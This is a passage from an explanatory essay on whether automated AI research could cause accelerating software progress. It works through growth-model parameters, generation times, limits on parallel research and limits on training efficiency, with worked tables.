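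4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks.

The calculation combines two measurements of training efficiency. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from Ho and colleagues' capability index, which implies a sixfold gain each year, but λ and β come from older estimates. The older doubling time for language models was about eight months. Using eight months for the first doubling lengthens the forecast from 17 months to 30. Using the newer rate throughout would instead lower β to about 0.57 and shorten the forecast to about nine months. The nine-month figure is rough because it applies the faster rate to all three fields behind the average and assumes that research effort grew no faster than before.

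The forecast also sets φ to 1. Suppose φ is 0.5 instead, so that doubling training efficiency increases effective research labour by only 41%. Measuring progress in units of research labour then doubles β to 2.02 and leaves λ at 1.40. The exponent λ − β becomes −0.62, so each doubling of labour takes about 1.5 times as long as the last. At the starting pace, labour takes nine months to double, because efficiency has to double twice.

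| φ | β for research labour | Months for the first four doublings of labour | Time for labour to grow 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.02 | 9, 14, 21, 33 | 6.4 years |
| 1 | 1.01 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2.3, 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 4.5 months |

Training efficiency has an r of 1.39 in every row. Progress accelerates if φ is above 1/1.39, or 0.72, and slows if φ is below that.

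*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, has a default r of 1.25, not far below Chan and colleagues' 1.39, but its λ exceeds its β by only 0.08, compared with 0.39 in their estimate. With these values and the same initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up would take about six years and require software to improve about three-trillion-fold. This is not *GATE*'s own forecast, since the model also includes hardware growth.

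### The time needed to build each generation

The next three objections concern the model itself, so they would remain even with a better metric. Ord argues that AI progress comes in steps. An AI system has to find an improvement, and a company has to build it into the next system before that system can start looking for more. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current capability. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite after any number of generations. In a continuous version of the model, capability reaches infinity after one generation time.

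Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. The size of each generation's improvement matters much less, as long as the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

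The time needed to train each new model might delay the later doublings in Chan and colleagues' timetable. The third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, but they note that training runs can last three months or more. If each generation took three months, a new model would eventually need to be about 50 times as efficient as the last to keep to the timetable. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model without retraining it, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

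In one course Ord thinks likely, growth accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time cannot fall further, and finally levels off. An r above 1 estimated from a continuous model would then indicate a temporary acceleration. The steady rate would depend on the shortest possible generation time, which r does not measure. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

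He also shows that some changes of metric overturn a forecast of acceleration but not a forecast of infinite growth. Whether progress is faster than exponential can depend on whether an analyst uses A or its logarithm. But if A becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

This does not hold for every pair of metrics. If a system never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's suite, its METR time horizon could become infinite, while its success rate on those tasks would only reach 100%. The system might still be unable to do other kinds of research, so an infinite time horizon would not necessarily mean infinite capability.

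### Limits to parallel research

The Jones equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there are already. Trammell argues this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

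He therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as tools that organise teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the total supply of research labour and the amount that can usefully work at once.

Suppose λ and β have Chan and colleagues' values, and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency doubles. Once the number of researchers exceeds the number who can usefully work at once, the outcome depends on how quickly that limit rises.

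| Rise in the limit when efficiency doubles | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% faster |
| 80% | 13% faster |
| 65% | No change |
| 40% | 20% slower |

r is 1.39 in all four cases. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for acceleration on fixed hardware in Trammell's model, but it is no longer sufficient. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion, because a limit on parallel work can only reduce effective effort.

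Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than this limit, so historical estimates of r probably contain little information about it. An automated laboratory might be very different, because today's leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions. They also note that economists have tested these growth models mainly on technologies that improved by a few percent a year.

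AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately, so the limit could jump when AI takes over the research. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. His objection also applies less to progress from smarter AI researchers than to progress from more of them.

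Researchers could measure the limit by giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and the same amount of time. The team size at which extra agents stopped helping would be an estimate of the limit. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

### Limits to efficiency

How long r can stay above 1 depends on how far software is from its limits. Forethought estimates that when AI first automates AI research, training efficiency will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its limit. Part of this gap is the difference between AI and human learning. If the first such system needs 10²⁸ FLOP of training and a human brain uses about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning, AI could become about 10,000 times as efficient before matching a person. With uncertainty in both figures,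 this part of the gap is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden think AI could gain the remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude by going beyond human learning. Human brains, for example, learn from little data for their size, and people spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research. These estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and Forethought calls this limit a massive remaining uncertainty. Ord lists reasons why progress might stop sooner, including a lack of training data for some skills and limits specific to neural networks.

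In Forethought's model, r starts at r₀, falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, and reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration stops when r falls to 1, after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the possible doublings. With ten orders of magnitude left to gain, using different values from the first table as r₀ greatly changes how far software improves before acceleration stops.

| Starting r | Improvement before progress starts to slow |
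|---|---|
| 1.07 | 4.5-fold |
| 1.36 | 440-fold |
| 3.0 | 5-million-fold |

Acceleration starts in all three cases, but in the first it ends after barely two doublings. The steady fall in r is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If returns stayed high until software was close to its limit, even a starting r of 1.07 could sustain a long acceleration, although it would build slowly.
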